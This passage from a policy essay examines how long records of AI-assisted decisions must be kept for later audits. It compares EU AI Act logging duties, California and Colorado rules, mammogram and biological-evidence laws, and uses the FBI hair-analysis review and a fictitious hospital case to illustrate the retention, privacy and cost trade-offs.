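Three exonerations had thus led to the discovery of 1,306 documents with the same kind of fault. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of the 28 FBI analysts had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports. "Erroneous" means that the statement went beyond the science, not that the defendant was innocent. If the FBI had rechecked only the work of the three analysts involved in the exonerations, it would have missed most of the problem.

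The reviewers used laboratory reports where they had no transcript, and the difference between 93% and 50% shows how much the type of record can matter. Testimony is longer than a report, so it offers more chances for a mistake, but Cole and colleagues think it more likely that examiners overstated their findings in court to help win the case. Many of the reports may also have come from cases that ended in guilty pleas. Whatever the reason, a laboratory report is a poor guide to what a jury heard. An audit that relies on stored AI scores may have the same problem, because a score may be a poor guide to what the doctor saw.

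A fault may also be less common in related work. The FBI had trained hundreds of state and local examiners, so many people expected to find the same problem in their testimony. Cole and colleagues found erroneous testimony from those examiners in only 39% of 99 exoneration cases. The comparison is loose, because the researchers lacked complete transcripts for most of their cases. But it is a reason to test a newer or customised version of a faulty AI model rather than assume it has the fault to the same degree.

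The FBI has not published the transcripts, case names or full coding rules from its review, and it is unclear how it chose the 2,213 documents. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the review or judge how typical its results are. The last field in the record specification, for who checked a case and why, would prevent part of this problem.

The hospital in the fictitious example could follow the same steps. It reruns LungCheck 3.1 on the patient's scan and finds that digitally removing a metal surgical clip beside the tumour raises the score from 18 to 64. Its records list 52,000 scans that doctors read with LungCheck, 9,000 of them with version 3.1. The saved images show that 240 of those 9,000 contain clips. Doctors reread the 240 and find seven more patients who need a follow-up scan.

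The hospital needed the images to find the clips, and without the version number it would have had to reread perhaps 1,400 scans with clips, covering every version. To estimate an overall error rate or find unsuspected faults, it would also have to check a random sample of the other 8,760 scans.

Version 3.1 probably misreads clips at other hospitals too. The first hospital can't search their files, so it should report the fault to the developer, who knows which customers have that version and can tell them what to look for.

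## What the law requires to be kept, and the case against keeping more

A hospital can trace a fault like LungCheck's only if it still has the scans and scores. The law requires some such records, but mostly so that organisations can prove they followed the rules, while an auditor needs records that show whether the decisions were right. As of December 2026, none of the main European or American rules requires people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. The clearest duty to collect outcomes comes from American regulations on mammograms, which were written for radiologists rather than software.

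### Six months of logs in the European Union

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, many police and court tools, and much medical AI. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Developers (Article 19) and the organisations using the systems (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can set a different period.

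None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but a regulation published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless the developer substantially changes them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A private employer could therefore use an old ranking tool for years without the Act requiring any logs.

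For most systems, the Act states what the logs are for, such as spotting risks, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. In *ComplianceAtlas*, a tool for checking compliance, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) read the Act as expecting a log to identify the system, its version, the time, the input, the output and the operator. With those fields, an auditor could establish what advice a recruiter received and find other decisions that used the same faulty version, but could not tell whether the advice changed the recruiter's mind. Article 72 requires developers to monitor how their systems perform after sale, but nobody has to find out whether each piece of advice was right.

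The Act is more specific about facial recognition searches. The log has to show when the search took place, which database it used, which images led to a match, and who verified the result. The police also have to document each search in the case file, which would prevent the kind of affidavit that attributed Randal Quran Reid's identification to "a credible source". An auditor could use these records to study false matches, but they would be little help in finding culprits the software missed, because the Act requires input images to be kept only for searches that produced a match.

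### California's rules on police reports and hiring

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports that officers write with AI, for example with Draft One. Under the enacted text, in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, the only draft a department must keep is the first, defined as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The department must keep it for as long as it keeps the official report. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore instead describes a duty to keep all drafts and a log of who edited them. The bill as introduced did cover all drafts, according to LegiPlex, but legislators narrowed it.

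An auditor can compare the first draft with the filed report to see whether a false statement came from the software or appeared during editing. The department also has to record who used the software and which footage it processed. But the law doesn't require the department to record the software's version, the officer's own account from before they read the draft, or how the case ended. This section of the code also doesn't require the department to keep the footage, so the draft could outlast the recording an auditor would check it against.

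Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep automated-decision data from hiring for at least four years (California Civil Rights Department, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). The previous period was two years. The four years run from the creation of the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later (California Employers Association, 2026). The rule also covers tools that only help a person decide. Employers must keep the data that went into the tool, the results, and any data used to customise the tool for them (Data Protection Report, 2025).

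This is the most useful of the new rules for an auditor, because it preserves the scores of rejected applicants. With those scores, the auditor can compare selection rates between groups and correct for range restriction. The rule doesn't require employers to find out how rejected applicants fared elsewhere, or to ask recruiters for their view before showing them the score. Employers probably have to keep performance reviews that affect pay or promotion, since the rule also covers ordinary personnel records. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier draft also covered all the data used to train the model and applied to companies that sell the tools. The final version dropped both provisions, so an auditor may be unable to trace a bias to the training data.

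### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of the suit, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

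The new law covers AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and several other services. Developers and users must keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. For users, the period starts on the date of the decision, as Lathrop GPM confirms. The bill's text as amended in early May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), requires developers' records to include version identifiers and change logs, but users' records only "may" include them. An auditor might therefore learn which version was running on a given day but not what it advised about a particular applicant. The text also does not require records of outcomes or of a prior judgement.

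Draft rules that the state's attorney general published in October could change companies' incentives. An AI output would count as a material influence if it was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. The company could rebut this with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that somebody independently reviewed the information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this test confuses correlation with causation.

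He is right that a match proves little. In Dane County, judges usually made the recommended choice even without seeing the recommendation. But the best way for a company to rebut the presumption would be to produce an answer its employee recorded before the advice appeared. The draft rule would therefore give companies a reason to keep prior judgements, even though no law requires them to.

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January, will help this kind of audit much less. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules don't apply if a person understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. That exempts many AI-influenced decisions, including those where the person nearly always follows the advice.

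### Medical records

American hospitals mostly work under older rules about charts and images. Medicare requires hospitals that treat its patients to keep medical records for at least five years, and states can require longer. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, sets no retention period for medical records. These rules require hospitals to keep an AI tool's output only if it becomes part of the record. Colorado's new law includes health care, but Ropes & Gray (2026) describe its duties for health care organisations as more targeted than those in the 2024 act.

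The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) explains why police should keep AI drafts by recounting a case that a doctor described at a California legislative hearing. AI software had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that keeps only the note the doctor signed.

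Breast imaging has a much better rule. US federal regulations require clinics to keep mammograms for at least five years, or ten if the woman has no more mammograms there. Clinics must also collect outcomes by following up positive mammograms and comparing them with pathology results. If they learn that a woman they screened has developed cancer, they must review her earlier images. An auditor could run new software on the old images and compare its results with the outcomes.

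Such an audit would still suffer from verification bias, because the clinic may never hear about a cancer that another hospital finds after a clear mammogram. The regulations also don't require the clinic to save the marks AI software put on the image, or the radiologist's opinion before seeing those marks.

### The older model: biological evidence

In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that police who lose potentially useful evidence violate a defendant's rights only if they act in bad faith. Police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, which limited the tests laboratories could run. In 2000, newer DNA methods cleared Larry Youngblood, the man convicted of the crime.

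The Constitution gave prisoners so little protection that they needed legislation. A 2004 federal law requires the government to preserve biological evidence while anyone is in prison for the crime, with some practical exceptions. If an item is too bulky to store, for example, officials can keep a piece large enough for DNA testing. They can also destroy evidence if they notify the prisoner and receive no request for a test within 180 days. This could harm people who don't respond to notices, like those who didn't respond to Virginia's letters.

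Virginia's 2001 law relies on the convicted person to ask a court to have evidence preserved, normally for up to 15 years. That would have been too short for Marvin Anderson, whose DNA test came about 19 years after the crime.

The federal rule fits audits better because its retention period depends on how long a mistake could keep somebody in prison. A similar rule for AI would require a court to keep a risk score, and the information behind it, until the person's release. Like the evidence laws, it would preserve the material for a later test without requiring anyone to run one. It wouldn't help people who have served their sentence but still have a wrongful conviction on their record.

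### How long the truth takes

The table compares the minimum retention periods with the wait for evidence that could expose an error.

| Record | Minimum period | Later evidence | Typical wait | Will the record still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU log from a hiring tool | Six months | First annual performance review | About a year | Not necessarily |
| EU log from breast-screening software | Six months | Interval cancer | Up to two years, plus any registry delay | Usually not, if deleted at the minimum |
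| EU log of a facial recognition search | Six months | Public report of a wrongful arrest | A median of nine to ten months in known US cases | Often not, if deleted at the minimum |
| Colorado compliance records | Three years | Default on a five-year loan | Up to five years | Only for early defaults |
| California hiring data | Four years | A rejected applicant's later career | About three years | Yes |
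| American mammogram | Five or ten years | Interval cancer | Up to two years | Yes, but the AI's marks may not |
| First AI draft of a Californian police report | As long as the official report | Exoneration | Often more than a decade | Only if the department keeps the report that long |
| Biological evidence in a US federal case | While somebody is in prison for the crime | Exoneration | Often more than a decade | Usually, while the person is in prison |

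Keeping logs for six months is long enough for some checks. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Robert Dillon 59 days after his arrest, so his lawyers could have requested a log kept for six months in time. When evidence takes longer to arrive, an organisation can decide how long to keep records by adding the wait for the outcome, the delay before anyone reports it, and the time an audit takes. For interval cancers, the wait is two years until the next screening. Allowing another year or two for reporting and the audit suggests keeping records for about four years.

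### Privacy and expungement

Keeping records for a long time has drawbacks, including risks to the people in them. A hacker can steal the files, or an official can use them for another purpose. The Californian committee notes that police adopted body cameras to make officers accountable, but the cameras have increasingly become surveillance tools, in some cases with facial recognition. Data Protection Report adds that a hiring tool's data may include sensitive personal details that need extra security.

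European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to delete it when they no longer need it. The new EU regulation applies the same idea to bias testing. Developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but Cuatrecasas explains that they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. An auditor who later doubted the correction would not have the original data to check it against.

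Checking past decisions is a legitimate purpose, and European law allows longer storage for research and statistics with suitable safeguards. An organisation can therefore justify each field it keeps by naming the check that depends on it. That justification doesn't cover data kept only because it may be useful one day. It would not have covered Mary Jane Burton's swabs, because nobody at her laboratory in the 1970s could have named DNA testing as the purpose. Open-ended storage is easiest to defend where an undiscovered mistake could keep somebody in prison. It is much harder to defend for videos of rejected job applicants, where the likely benefit to each person is small and a leak could embarrass thousands.

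Expungement is harder, because the person with the strongest claim to deletion is often the one whose case reveals the software's error. Someone police wrongly arrested shouldn't have to worry that an employer or another officer will find the file. One compromise is to delete the file but keep an anonymous entry, such as "arrest after a face match, charges dropped, alibi proven". An auditor could then count the error, but wouldn't have the details needed to investigate it.

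The entry would have to be brief, because a description of a man arrested more than 300 miles from the crime could identify Dillon to anyone who had read the news. If the authorities want to keep more, they should ask the person for consent. People who agree will differ from those who refuse, but the anonymous entries will at least show how many cases are missing from the detailed files.

### Lawsuits and cost

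A record of an error can help someone sue. Colorado's law limits this risk because only the attorney general can enforce it. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that individuals therefore can't sue violators under the law. But they can still sue under older discrimination laws and ask for the same records.

Records can also help a defendant. In California, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to an employer's defense against a discrimination claim. Waddell and colleagues list what counts, including how recent the tests were and how the employer responded to them. An employer that kept no records would find it hard to show any of this.

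The fear of lawsuits is more reasonable when checks are voluntary. Suppose two companies use the same faulty hiring tool, and only one audits it. Only that company now has an audit document that a plaintiff could use against it. Requiring both companies to keep the same basic records would remove much of this disadvantage.

The cost of storage depends mostly on the kind of record. If the text of an AI system's advice and the related decision takes up 20 kilobytes, a million records need 20 gigabytes, less than the storage on most phones. If each record also includes a one-gigabyte video, a million need about 50,000 times as much. Staff time can cost more than the storage, because somebody has to link the records, answer requests for them and remove private details.

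California's police chiefs and a large officers' association opposed SB 524. Its author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, replied in the committee's analysis that existing products had the necessary features. AGORA's *California SB 524* includes a clause under which the state may have to reimburse local agencies if a commission finds that the law imposes costs on them. The committee cites the only randomised trial of whether AI saves officers time on reports, which found no measurable saving. A department that would save little time has less reason to accept extra record-keeping, though it could avoid that work by not using the software.

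Cost is a stronger objection for small organisations and for bulky raw material. Data Protection Report suggests that some small employers may decide automated hiring tools aren't worth the added expense. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost. Without one, neither side can say how many businesses would face a serious burden.

### Staff who write for the file

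People may write differently if they expect an auditor or a plaintiff's lawyer to read their notes. A doctor asked for a first opinion on a scan might recommend a follow-up scan for every patient, because an unnecessary one looks better in the file than a missed cancer. The records would then misstate what the doctor would have done without the software. Colorado's draft rule could have a similar effect in hiring, since a recruiter could protect the company by writing "reviewed independently" on every application.

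An organisation can reduce this problem by asking for a short answer, such as a probability, and by promising not to use individual answers in staff appraisals. It can also look for judgements recorded without real thought. If a recruiter typically records an "independent" judgement four seconds after opening a ten-page application, the auditor should disregard those judgements. The objection still holds for written reasons, which people can easily tailor to a future reader, so an auditor should rely more on timestamps and on the first and final answers.

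### Testing the compromises

One proposal is escrow, in which an outside body would hold sealed records and release them only on agreed conditions. This would make it harder for a company to delete an embarrassing file or for its staff to browse private ones. It would give less protection from lawsuits, because a court could order the body to open the records. The body would also need the power to open a random sample of records, not only those somebody has complained about.

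Keeping full records for only a random sample of cases would cut cost and privacy risk. An employer with 50,000 applications a year could keep the basic fields for all of them and the full file for 2%, or 1,000. If an auditor found no misread résumés among those 1,000, the share of misread résumés across all 50,000 would probably be below about 0.3%.

A sample is much worse at helping individuals. The fictitious hospital found 240 scans with surgical clips, and seven of those patients needed a follow-up. If it had kept only a random 2% of its scans, it would have had about five of the 240 and a 13% chance of having a scan from any of the seven patients. For decisions that can harm people's health or take away their freedom, it is safer to keep every full record until the later evidence has had time to appear, and only then cut the records down to a random sample. For people in prison, that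 means keeping the whole record at least until their release.

Restricted access lets researchers work with sensitive records without publishing them. Researchers can apply for this kind of access to the data behind Virginia's error rate. The FBI could have offered something similar for its hair-comparison transcripts, which would have let outsiders check its coding. This is less useful if the organisation under audit decides who gets access, because it can turn away its critics. An independent panel should decide instead, and researchers should be free to publish unwelcome results.

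Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send reports about mistakes to specialised safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those reports in court. The law doesn't protect the original medical records. A similar rule would suit AI. It would protect a hospital's analysis of why its software failed, but not the scans, scores and version numbers.

The dispute over Workday's bias tests shows why the raw records have to stay available. Without the company's analysis or its customers' data on applicants, the plaintiffs had little on which to base their own analysis. Protection for reported errors also shouldn't let an organisation keep a mistake from the people it affects. The seven patients need their follow-up scans even if telling them leads to a lawsuit.
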